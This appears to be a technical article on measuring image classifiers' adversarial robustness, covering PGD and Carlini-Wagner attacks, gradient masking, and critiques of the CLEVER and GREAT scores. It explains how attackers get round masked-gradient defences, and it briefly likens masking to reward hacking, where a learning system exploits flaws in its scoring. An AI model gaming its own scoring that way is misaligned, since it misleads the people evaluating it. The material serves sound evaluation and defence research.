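# Measuring a classifier's adversarial robustness without being misled by gradient masking

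## What is being measured, and how masked gradients distort it

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when somebody deliberately makes small changes to its input. According to the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute, NIST (2025), researchers showed in 2004 that they could fool spam filters this way, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made a large image classifier give wrong answers by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change no human can see.

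People usually measure robustness by attacking the model and counting how often the attack works. But an attack can fail either because no harmful change to the input exists or because one exists and the attack missed it. Most strong attacks use the model's gradients to search for such a change, so a model with useless gradients can pass the test without being robust.

### The classifier and the size of a change

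An image classifier takes in an image and returns one of K classes. The image is a list of numbers x, one for each pixel and colour channel, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, f_1(x) to f_K(x), and the classifier returns the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities, without changing which class ranks first.

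The margin of the top class c over a rival class j is the difference between their logits, g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x). The classifier predicts c as long as its margin over every rival is positive, so an attacker needs to push only one of these margins below zero to change the prediction.

The gradient of such a function is a list of slopes, one for each input number. Each slope is the rate at which the function's value changes as that number increases and the others stay fixed. Training uses the gradient with respect to the network's weights, while attacks use the gradient with respect to the image. The same software computes both by working backwards through the network.

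The size of a change δ is usually measured with an ℓp norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. These norms can rank two changes differently. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers. Shifting every one of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ size of about 0.03 and an ℓ2 size of about 1.74. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 in both norms, so this change is much larger than the first under ℓ∞ but smaller under ℓ2.

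Neither norm matches human perception very well. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, point out that shifting an image sideways by one pixel is invisible to people but tends to be a huge ℓ2 change. A robustness figure therefore holds only for the norm used to measure it.

An adversarial example is an input x + δ, with δ small in the chosen norm, that changes the classifier's answer to a wrong one. How hard it is to find one depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and any defence around it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) makes one exception for models that are randomised at test time, where the attacker knows the distribution of the randomness but not the particular draw. A black-box attacker can typically only submit inputs and see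 the outputs. White-box attacks suit builders testing their own models, since they have the weights and want to know the worst case. Mucsányi and colleagues object that such attacks are unrealistic because companies seldom release their weights, which is a fair point about outside attackers but has little force for these builders.

### Upper and lower bounds

The basic quantity is the minimum adversarial distortion: the size of the smallest change to a given input that alters the classifier's answer. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define it for an input x and a norm p in a way that comes to this:

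```
Δ(x) = min { ‖δ‖p : answer at x + δ  ≠  answer at x }
```

Each input has its own Δ. Computing it exactly means searching every possible change in thousands of dimensions, which is feasible only for very small networks, so in practice people compute upper or lower bounds.

An attack that succeeds gives an upper bound. If somebody produces an adversarial example of size 0.25, then the minimum is at most 0.25, whatever else may be true. A proof gives a lower bound: if somebody proves that no change of size 0.10 or less alters the answer, the minimum is at least 0.10. (The definition of the upper bound that Weng and colleagues print has an inequality the wrong way round. The adversarial example has to be no larger than the bound, or it establishes nothing.)

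```
0            0.10                        0.25
|-------------|---------------------------|------------->  size of change
  proved safe    true minimum is in here    an adversarial


example exists at 0.25
```

A better attack might find an adversarial example at 0.18 and move the right-hand mark down to that value, while a better proof might move the left-hand mark up to 0.15. A failed attack moves neither mark, so if a tester tries every attack they know with changes up to 0.20 and finds nothing, the true minimum could still be 0.11.

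According to Carlini and Wagner, proofs are sound but much harder to carry out, while attacks are practical but may give an upper bound too loose to be useful. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, adds that the lower bound is more valuable to a defender, because a security guarantee requires it and attacks supply only an upper bound.

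The usual summary for a whole test set is robust accuracy at ε, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly both unchanged and under every change of size up to ε. These are the correctly classified inputs whose minimum distortion is larger than ε. Attacks can only give an upper bound on this figure. If a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly and an attack within ε fools it on 30 of those, the tester reports 60%. The true figure is lower if any of the remaining 60 images have adversarial examples that the attack did not find.

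### How PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack search

Projected gradient descent (PGD) works with a fixed budget ε. The attacker picks a loss L, usually the cross-entropy, which grows as the network's probability for the correct class y shrinks, and tries to make it as large as possible without leaving the budget. The search starts at a random point within ε of the original image. At each step the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves every number up or down by a small amount α, according to the sign of its slope. If a step has carried the image outside the budget, the attacker projects it back, which for ℓ∞ just means clipping each number to within ε of where it began. (Each number must also stay between 0 and 1.) In symbols:

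```
x(t+1) = Project[ x(t) + α · sign( ∇x L(x(t), y) ) ]
```

The attacker repeats this for tens or hundreds of steps, then starts again from other random points. The older and weaker fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε.

The case for trusting PGD comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They restarted it 100,000 times on each of five images from CIFAR-10 and the handwritten-digit set MNIST, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they allowed that there might be isolated points with far higher loss that PGD would miss. Their networks had informative gradients, so the experiment gives no reason to trust PGD on a model whose gradients are uninformative. *Adversarial Robustness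 of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) nonetheless calls PGD the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that works. For a wrong class t that the attacker wants the model to output, the ℓ2 version minimises a sum of two terms:

```
‖δ‖²  +  c · max( [highest logit among classes other than t] − [logit of t],  0 )
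```

The first term is the squared size of the change. The second is positive until t has the top logit and zero from then on. The constant c sets the balance between them. If c is too small, the attack doesn't change the classifier's answer, and if c is too large, the change is bigger than necessary, so the attacker finds c by binary search. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of binary search, with 10,000 gradient steps in each. To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, they wrote each pixel as ½(tanh w + 1) and searched over w, which can be any number. They ran the search from several random starting points to avoid getting stuck. Running the attack against each wrong class and keeping the smallest successful change gives an upper bound on the minimum distortion.

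The choice of loss affects how small a change this attack can find. Carlini and Wagner tried seven losses, and the attack found changes about three times smaller with the best than with the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, which earlier work had mostly used. Its average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, so no single value of c could work for the whole search. The networks had no defence, yet the gradient near the original image was almost zero under cross-entropy and usable under another loss.

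### Gradient masking

PGD and CW both search for adversarial examples by following gradients, so they fail when the gradients don't lead to any. Gradient masking is any property of a model that makes its gradients useless for finding adversarial examples that still exist. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term, using the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares an input with stored examples and gives an attacker no useful gradient. Goodfellow lists several kinds of useless gradients, including those that are too small, point the wrong way, or are too noisy.

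In the simplest example, the input x is a single number between 0 and 1 that is rounded up to the next tenth before it reaches the network. The graph of the rounded value against x is a staircase with ten steps. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the edges between steps, where the value jumps. These edges are isolated points, so a random sample will practically never hit one.

Suppose the staircase function h rounds the input to a classifier f, whose margin is 0.65 − x. At x = 0.42, the margin of f alone has slope −1, and an attack that follows it to the right reaches the boundary after a change of 0.23. The deployed classifier f(h(x)), which includes the input processing, rounds 0.42 to 0.5 and so starts with a margin of 0.15. Its answer flips as soon as x passes 0.6, because the rounded value then jumps to 0.7, so a change of just over 0.18 is enough. In this example, the rounding has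 made the classifier slightly *less* robust, but the measured slope at 0.42 is zero, so a PGD step from there has length zero and the attack fails.

Step functions also occur in real systems. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes how they mask gradients in heavily quantised networks, whose numbers are rounded to a few levels to save memory. The derivative of the rounding is zero almost everywhere, so the network looks resistant to simple gradient attacks. An attacker can get round this by building adversarial examples on the smooth, full-precision version and using them against the quantised one.

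Athalye and colleagues call gradient masking "obfuscated gradients" when it results from a defence's design rather than from training, and they distinguish three kinds.

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or incorrect, because the defence contains a step that has no usable derivative or is numerically unstable. The staircase belongs here, as does a defence that compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it.
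- **Stochastic gradients** come from randomness at test time, either in the network or in some random transformation of the input. An attacker who computes the gradient from one draw gets a poor estimate of the average.
- **Vanishing and exploding gradients** come from defences that run a network many times over, feeding each output back in as the next input. Unrolled, this is one extremely deep network, and the slopes shrink to nothing or blow up on the way back through it.

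Gradient masking can be accidental. A designer may add JPEG compression because it seems likely to remove small malicious changes, and shatter the gradients without meaning to. Training can also cause masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) repeats a comparison with reward hacking, where a learning system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Similarly, a defence can end up relying on masked gradients despite its designers' best efforts. Masking is also common. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Masking still appears in current work, including in one of the models in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026).

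Gradient masking matters to a builder because a masked model passes a weak test and then fails a better one, even though the model hasn't changed. The Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence shows how far measured robustness can fall. It feeds the network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers using an operation called CrossMax. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked it on 100 test images with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, improving the attack step by step.

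| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, a standard off-the-shelf suite | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + examples made on a copy with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

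Every row below the first is a valid upper estimate of the same model's robust accuracy. Someone who stopped at the second row would conclude that the model classifies six out of ten images correctly under attack. Even the last row may still be an overestimate.

Attackers also make mistakes. An earlier version of this evaluation had a bug that let the changes grow to ten times the permitted size, so its results were wrong. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished adversarial examples to disk and check them with a separate script. Anyone can verify an upper bound on robustness by measuring the change to each input and running the classifier on it once, but there is no such check for an attack that found nothing.

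The builder wants to know the model's intrinsic robustness, meaning robustness that comes from the classifier itself rather than from the failure of a particular test. Weng and colleagues use the phrase in this sense. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) and the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) belong to a separate literature that uses it for the best robustness any classifier could reach on a given data distribution.

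There are three main approaches to measuring adversarial robustness. The first is to estimate the minimum distortion from the network's gradients around an input without running any attack, as the CLEVER score does. The second is to attack the model with full knowledge of its defence and repair the gradients where they are broken. BPDA, for instance, replaces the part of the model that breaks the gradients with a differentiable approximation when computing them. The third is to prove a lower bound on the minimum distortion instead of searching for adversarial examples.

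## Estimating robustness from a network's local slopes

The result of an attack depends on the attacker as well as the model, so Weng and colleagues argued for another kind of measurement. Researchers study adversarial examples both to devise attacks and to learn how robust a model is, and in principle these tasks should be independent. In practice, researchers measured robustness by the results of attacks, so that "the network robustness is entangled with the attack algorithms used for evaluation".

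Weng and colleagues used adversarial training as their example of the harm. The builder generates adversarial examples with some attack and adds them to the training data with the correct labels. The network will then do well in any test that uses the same attack, but a different one may still fool it. They wanted a measure like BLEU, a score for machine translation that depends only on the text and not on how a system produced it.

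Formal verification, which computes the exact minimum distortion, doesn't depend on an attack either, but it was very slow at the time. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) report in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that checking a single input on a network of a few hundred neurons could take hours. Their own score, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), starts from a mathematical guarantee and estimates the one quantity in it that is too hard to compute.

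### From a limit on slope to a safe distance

Suppose the network puts an image x0 in class c, and let g be the margin of c over one rival class. If g(x0) is 1.2 and g never falls by more than 8 per unit of distance, an attacker has to move the image by at least 1.2/8 = 0.15 to bring the margin to zero, whatever direction or algorithm they choose.

Mathematicians call a function with such a speed limit Lipschitz continuous, and the lowest limit that holds is its Lipschitz constant L:

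```
|g(x) − g(y)|  ≤  L · ‖x − y‖p        for all x and y
```

Setting x = x0 + δ and y = x0, and keeping the half of the inequality that limits the fall, gives

```
g(x0 + δ)  ≥  g(x0) − L · ‖δ‖p
```

The right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖p is smaller than g(x0)/L, so no change below that size lets the rival win.

A limit that holds over the whole input space is usually much too high to be useful, as *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) points out. The easy way to get one is to multiply together the most that each layer can stretch a distance. But the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reproduces a calculation in which these directions are unrelated. The product is then too large by a factor of about π for every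 layer after the first, or roughly 30,000 for ten layers. The directions in real networks are related, so this only indicates how bad the product can be.

Weng and colleagues therefore used the local Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest rate of change within a ball of radius R around x0. The guarantee then covers only changes that stay inside the ball:

```
safe distance  =  min( g(x0) / L ,  R )
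```

This is a lower bound on the change needed to reach one rival class. The smallest of these bounds over all rival classes is a lower bound on the minimum adversarial distortion. Hein and Andriushchenko published a bound of this form in 2017, but could compute it only for networks with one hidden layer.

Reducing the ball's radius R can only lower L, which raises the first term, but the result is capped at R. If L is exact, every R gives a valid bound, so a builder could try several values and keep the highest bound.

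Most image networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its graph has a kink at zero, where the slope is undefined. Weng and colleagues proved that the guarantee still holds for these networks. A straight line from x0 to x0 + δ crosses only finitely many kinks, and L limits the change on each piece between them, so it also limits the total change. But a function with jumps, such as a staircase, has no finite L, and Goodfellow's objection to the score starts from this fact.

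### Matching the gradient's norm to the attacker's

The steepest rate of change depends on how one measures distance. Suppose the input has two numbers and the slopes of g are 3 and −4. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can move both numbers by 0.1, which lowers the margin by 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the best move is directly opposite the gradient, which lowers the margin by 0.1 × √(3² + 4²) = 0.5. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, so with an ℓ1 budget of 0.1 the best move is to change only the second number, which has the steeper slope. This lowers the margin by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4.

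The three multipliers, 7, 5 and 4, are the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of the gradient. In general, when an attacker's changes are measured in ℓp, the multiplier is the ℓq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓq norm is called the dual norm of ℓp. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* has a short proof that this gives the right L. By the mean value theorem, the total change in g between x0 and x0 + δ equals the change that the gradient at some point on the line between them would produce. Hölder's inequality limits that change to the q-norm of the gradient times the p-norm of δ:

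```
g(x0 + δ)  =  g(x0) + ∇g(x0 + sδ) · δ          for some s between 0 and 1
           ≥  g(x0) − ‖∇g(x0 + sδ)‖q · ‖δ‖p
           ≥  g(x0) − L · ‖δ‖p                 where L = largest ‖∇g‖q in the ball
```

Measuring robustness now means finding the largest gradient norm in a ball. The duality also explains why ℓ∞ scores are so small. If all 3,072 slopes at a CIFAR-10 image were the same size, the gradient's ℓ1 norm would be about 55 times its ℓ2 norm, so the safe distance in ℓ∞ would be about 55 times smaller than in ℓ2.

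### How CLEVER estimates the steepest slope

Computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard in general: nobody knows an efficient method, and most experts doubt that one exists. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that even approximating it efficiently is impossible to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the number of inputs. Methods with guarantees exist for small problems. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) divides the neighbourhood into boxes, discards those that cannot contain the maximum and divides the rest further. With n inputs, each division turns one box into 2ⁿ, so the method is infeasible for colour images.

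CLEVER samples the ball instead. For one image and one rival class, the procedure is:

1. Draw a batch of points at random, uniformly from the ball of radius R around the image.
2. At each point, compute the gradient of the margin by working backwards through the network, and take its q-norm.
3. Keep the largest norm in the batch and throw the others away.
4. Repeat this for many batches, which gives a list of maxima.
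5. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the list. This is a family of curves with a definite upper end, and the fit picks the curve that makes the observed maxima most probable.
6. Read the upper end of the fitted curve as L, divide the margin at the original image by it, and cap the result at R.

For an untargeted score, the tester repeats all this for every rival class and takes the smallest result.

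It would be simpler to use the largest norm in the whole sample as L. But that norm can't exceed the true maximum and will usually fall below it, which makes the score too high. Suppose the true maximum in the example above is 8, but steep places are rare, so that the chance of drawing a norm within t of the maximum is (t/8)⁴. The largest norm in a batch of 1,024 points will typically be about 6.7. Even among 512,000 points the largest will typically be about 7.7, and dividing the margin of 1.2 by it gives 0.156, which slightly overstates the safe distance. The fitted curve estimates the true maximum from how the batch maxima are spread below it. If the estimate is 8, the score is 0.15.

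Sampling makes the score practical to compute for large networks, though still slow. On a single GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, Weng and colleagues needed 2.9 seconds for a batch of 1,024 gradients on MobileNet, a compact image classifier, and 8.9 seconds on the larger Inception-v3. At that speed, 500 batches on Inception-v3 take about 75 minutes for one image and one rival class. The researchers found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave a reasonably accurate score, and they advised testers to keep doubling the number until the score stops changing.

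Untargeted scores take a lot of computation when there are many classes. The project's code page, *CLEVER* by huanzhang12, recommends the score for the runner-up class as a rough substitute, since that class is usually one of the easiest to reach. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes an open-source library that includes CLEVER among its metrics, so builders need not implement it themselves.

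### The theory behind the fit

The choice of curve in step 5 comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. Take the largest of n independent draws, rescale it suitably, and let n grow. If its distribution settles towards a limit that is not just a single point, the limit belongs to one of three families: Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull. The Gumbel and Fréchet curves go on upwards for ever. The reverse Weibull stops at a ceiling a:

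```
probability that the maximum is at most y  =  exp( −((a − y)/b)^c )    for y < a

=  1                        for y ≥ a
```

The parameter b describes how widely the maxima spread below the ceiling, and c describes the shape of that spread. Gradient norms inside the ball cannot exceed L, so Weng and colleagues chose the family with a ceiling and used the fitted a to estimate L.

This reasoning makes the fit plausible but doesn't prove it right. A ceiling rules out the Fréchet family but not the Gumbel, because the maxima of some bounded quantities also follow a Gumbel curve in the limit.

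ReLU networks raise a more awkward problem. Weng and colleagues prove in an appendix that, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the gradient norm takes only finitely many values. Such a network divides the input space into regions and is linear inside each, so the gradient is constant there. With two inputs and three hidden neurons, there are at most seven regions. If the steepest region inside the ball has any volume, a large enough sample will include a point from it, and the maximum will then equal L exactly. The limiting distribution of the maxima is therefore a single point, a case the theorem does not cover. A network with hundreds of neurons has so many regions that a batch of 1,024 points may be far too small for this to happen. A smooth curve may then describe the maxima well, but this has to be tested empirically.

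Weng and colleagues checked the fits with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between a fitted curve and the data. On every network, at least 93% of the fits passed at the usual 5% level, and on most networks more than 99% did. A calibrated test at this level should reject about 5% of fits even when the curve is exactly right, so pass rates above 99% are a little too high. Weng and colleagues probably tested each curve on the same data they had used to fit it, which makes the test lenient. Even a good fit to the sampled maxima gives no information about a steep region so small that no sample landed in it.

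### The 2018 experiments

Weng and colleagues tested the score on eleven networks. Four classified MNIST digits and four classified CIFAR-10 pictures. Each group of four included a network with a single hidden layer, a seven-layer convolutional network (CNN), and two defended versions of the CNN. One defence was defensive distillation, which retrains the network on the class probabilities from an earlier network, using a modified softmax. The other was bounded ReLU, which caps each neuron's output. The other three networks, Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and MobileNet, classified photographs from ImageNet, a much larger dataset whose images had 150,528 numbers each.

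They used 500 batches of 1,024 points with R = 5, which comes to 512,000 gradients for each image and rival class. For comparison, they ran the CW attack and an iterated version of FGSM on the same images, and they tuned both until they succeeded every time. The averages for untargeted ℓ2 changes were:

| Network | Distance found by CW | CLEVER score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.113 | 0.819 |
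| MNIST, CNN | 1.500 | 0.721 |
| MNIST, CNN with distillation | 1.548 | 0.865 |
| MNIST, CNN with bounded ReLU | 1.337 | 0.833 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.253 | 0.219 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 0.195 | 0.072 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN with distillation | 0.285 | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN with bounded ReLU | 0.159 | 0.045 |

Every score is below the corresponding CW distance, as an estimated lower bound should be, but the gap varies widely. The score is 87% of the CW distance for the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer and only 37% for the CNN. The gaps are wider in ℓ∞, where the score for the CIFAR-10 CNN is 0.002 and the iterated FGSM attack needs 0.018.

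Weng and colleagues suggested treating a score far below the distance that an attack needs as a warning that there may be a better attack nobody has found yet. But the score may also just be too pessimistic, and a builder can't tell which is the case from the gap alone.

The score and the CW attack distance usually moved in the same direction when a defence was added. Distillation raised both measures on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the CW distance rose from 0.195 to 0.285 and the score from 0.072 to 0.130. Bounded ReLU lowered both on CIFAR-10, and Weng and colleagues concluded that it was ineffective there. On MNIST, however, bounded ReLU raised the score from 0.721 to 0.833 but lowered the CW distance from 1.500 to 1.337. Weng and colleagues counted this as a case where a defence had made the network more resilient, but the attack results don't support that.

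In an example from the code page, ResNet-50 correctly classified a photograph as a bustard, a large ground bird, with ptarmigan as the runner-up.

| Class the attacker wants | CLEVER score (ℓ2) | Distance found by CW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ptarmigan (runner-up) | 0.132 | 0.160 |
| Pay-phone (chosen at random) | 0.612 | 0.820 |
| Chickadee (least likely) | 0.644 | 0.853 |

Each score here is a little below the attack distance, and the scores correctly show that the ptarmigan is by far the easiest target. They vary slightly from run to run because the points are random.

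The experiments also included an older way to estimate L, which Wood and Zhang proposed in 1996 for functions of one variable. It computes the slope between pairs of sampled points, whereas CLEVER uses the gradient at single points. For the CIFAR-10 CNN with the least likely class as the target, the older method gave an average safe distance of 2.63 and CLEVER gave 0.16, but CW had found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.84. The line between two random points in 3,072 dimensions is almost at right angles to the gradient, so the slope along it is only a small fraction of the steepest slope, which the gradient norm gives directly.

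### Where the scores were too high

A score above the CW distance is certainly wrong as a lower bound, because CW has produced an adversarial example closer than the supposedly safe distance. The same holds for averages over the same images. Of the 33 average ℓ2 scores for particular target classes that Weng and colleagues report, five are higher than the CW average:

| Network | Target class | Distance found by CW | CLEVER score |
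| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | least likely | 2.349 | 3.312 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | random | 1.923 | 2.565 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | runner-up | 1.404 | 1.583 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | runner-up | 1.128 | 1.383 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | runner-up | 0.262 | 0.599 |

There had been signs of a problem with the bounded ReLU network. It had the lowest pass rate on the test of fit, and it was the only MNIST or CIFAR-10 network whose score still changed much with the number of batches. A bounded neuron's output is flat above its limit as well as below zero, so random points may often land where many neurons have zero slope. That would make the estimate of L too low, though Weng and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

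The two networks with one hidden layer are also puzzling because their scores hardly depend on the target. On CIFAR-10 the scores are 0.620 for the least likely class, 0.597 for a random class and 0.599 for the runner-up. One would expect a clearly lower score for the runner-up, as with the other CIFAR-10 networks, because the margin over the runner-up is by definition the smallest. The untargeted scores for the same two networks look reasonable, so the targeted figures may contain an error.

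Averages can also hide errors on individual images. For Inception-v3 with the least likely target, the score exceeded the CW distance on 25% of the images, even though the average score (0.524) was below the average CW distance (0.628). The share was 23% for random targets and 15% for the runner-up, while for ResNet-50 and MobileNet it never went above 4%. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small in these cases. However, these percentages may undercount the errors, because CW may have missed closer adversarial examples.

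The choice of R = 5 may have contributed to the errors. In thousands of dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies just inside its surface. For a CIFAR-10 image, the chance that a uniformly drawn point falls within 4.9 of the centre is about 10⁻²⁷. All 512,000 gradients were therefore measured at a distance of about 5 from the image, whereas CW found adversarial examples for the CNN at an average distance of about 0.2. The score is still informative if the slopes are similar at both distances, but the method doesn't check whether they are.

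None of these errors affects the guarantee, which holds whenever L is at least as large as the true constant. A score that can never be too high requires replacing the sampled estimate with a proven upper bound on L. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes such bounds for local regions, using balls with radii from 1/2 down to 1/256, and compares them with the success rates of attacks of the same size on one conventionally trained network and one trained for robustness. The bounds and the success rates broadly rose and fell together.

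### Adding curvature

The first-order bound assumes that the margin falls at the steepest rate found anywhere in the ball, all the way from x0. Often the slope is much gentler at x0 and steepens only gradually away from it. To account for this, Weng and colleagues derived a second bound in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that uses the slope at x0 and a limit on how quickly the slope can change.

The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, describes how the gradient changes from place to place. Let γ be the margin at x0, b the norm of the gradient at x0, and a the largest norm of the Hessian anywhere in the ball. Then

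```
g(x0 + δ)  ≥  γ − b·‖δ‖ − ½·a·‖δ‖²
```

The margin stays positive until the right-hand side reaches zero. Solving that quadratic equation gives

```
safe distance  =  min( (−b + √(b² + 2aγ)) / a ,  R )
```

Suppose the margin is 1.2 as before, the slope at the image is 6, and the largest slope in the ball is 8. The first-order bound is then 1.2/8, or 0.15. If a is 4, the second-order bound is (−6 + √45.6)/4, or about 0.19, which is better. If a is 40, it is about 0.14, which is worse. With exact values of L and a, the builder could use whichever bound is higher. This is riskier with sampled estimates, since the higher score may be the one with the larger error.

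The printed theorem mistakenly defines b with the p-norm of the gradient, whereas the proof needs the q-norm. The two norms are the same in ℓ2, which all the experiments used.

The bound requires a twice-differentiable network, such as one that uses tanh or softplus instead of ReLU. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so its Hessian is zero wherever it exists, and the samples would miss all the bending at the kinks. Weng and colleagues estimated *a* in the ℓ2 case by sampling points in the ball as before and finding the Hessian's norm at each point by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix until the vector lines up with the direction the matrix stretches most. They then fitted an extreme value distribution to these norms.

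They compared the two versions on a seven-layer tanh network that classified 72.6% of CIFAR-10 validation images correctly, with 100 batches of 200 samples for each:

| Target class | First-order score | Second-order score | Images where second-order was higher | Distance found by CW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least likely | 0.057 | 0.051 | 46% | 0.310 |
| Random | 0.049 | 0.036 | 24% | 0.264 |
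| Runner-up | 0.024 | 0.026 | 82% | 0.101 |

The second-order version helped most with the runner-up class, where it gave a higher score on 82% of the images, by 58% on average. But on the other 18% the first-order score was higher by an average of 77%, so the overall averages barely differed. For random targets the second-order version was usually worse. Weng and colleagues took the similar averages as a sign that the two scores agree. The distances found by the CW attack were roughly four to seven times as large as either score, so on this network the extra curvature information did little to narrow the range in which the true minimum could lie.

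## Later scores that avoid running attacks

Computing CLEVER requires full access to the network and a very large number of gradients. Later scores take far less computation, and most need only the network's outputs. Gradient masking still affects some of them, even though none requires gradients.

### Confidence on generated images

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, proposed a score for a whole classifier instead of for single images. The test images come from a generative model, a network that turns random numbers into realistic pictures. The tester runs the classifier once on each picture and records how far its confidence in the correct class exceeds its confidence in the strongest rival:

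```
local score  =  √(π/2) · max( p_c − [highest p among the other classes],  0 )
```

Here p_c is the confidence in the correct class c. Confidences lie between 0 and 1 and come from either the softmax or the sigmoid function, which is applied to each logit separately. A misclassified picture scores 0, and the highest possible score is √(π/2), or about 1.253. GREAT Score is the average of the local scores. Li and colleagues used 500 pictures, enough to put the average within about 0.08 of its true value 95% of the time. They present the result as a certified lower bound on the average minimum ℓ2 distortion.

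The method took between 0.007 and 0.038 seconds per picture on the CIFAR-10 networks, compared with between 3.6 and 61 seconds for AutoAttack. It also works on systems whose weights are secret. Li and colleagues scored six online services that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and all six scored lower on faces with glasses. When they checked this on one service, DeepFace, with a black-box attack, DeepFace's accuracy was 65.8% on faces with glasses and 89.0% on faces without.

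### What the GREAT Score guarantee covers

The constant √(π/2) comes from a lemma about averages. Let h be any function with values between 0 and 1, however jagged it is, and let z be Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in every direction. The average of h(u + z) over z changes by at most √(2/π), or about 0.80, per unit of ℓ2 distance in u. Randomized smoothing, which builds provably robust classifiers by averaging a classifier's answers over noisy copies of the image, uses the same lemma.

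In Li and colleagues' proof, the generator turns a list of random numbers z into a picture G(z), with no noise added to the picture itself, and h(z) is the confidence gap on that picture. The lemma therefore limits how fast the average gap changes when the generator's *inputs* shift. The proof then applies the same limit to a change δ added to the finished pictures, which the lemma doesn't cover. Even if it did, a positive average gap would not mean that every picture keeps its class. The guarantee therefore holds for a Gaussian average over the generator's inputs, not for the classifier itself.

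The theorem fails for a simple step classifier. Let each image be a single number, spread evenly between 0 and 1, with class A below 0.5 and class B above. Suppose the network always gives the correct class a confidence of 1 and the other class 0. Every image then gets the maximum local score, so the GREAT Score is 1.253. But the average distance from an image to the boundary is 0.25, and no image is more than 0.5 away from it. The classifier also masks its gradients completely, since its slope is zero everywhere except at the boundary.

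The published results also contradict the claim that the local scores are lower bounds on the minimum distortion. One of the defended CIFAR-10 networks has an average score of 1.216 in the calibrated version of the method. On the generated pictures, AutoAttack left this network with 87.2% accuracy for changes of up to 0.5, so at least 12.8% of the pictures have a minimum distortion of 0.5 or less. If the claim held, those pictures would score at most 0.5 and the others at most 1.253, so the average would be at most 1.157. The same calculation gives a contradiction for ten of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks. Li and colleagues missed this because they compared average scores, which were always below the average distance found by CW, and checked only 20 pictures individually.

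Calibration means choosing a temperature, a number that divides the inputs to the softmax or sigmoid. It raised this network's score from 0.507 to 1.216. But changing the temperature never changes which class ranks first, so the minimum distortion stayed the same. With a softmax output, a low enough temperature brings the confidence gap close to 1 on every correctly classified picture, which raises the score to nearly 1.253 times the classifier's accuracy without making it more robust.

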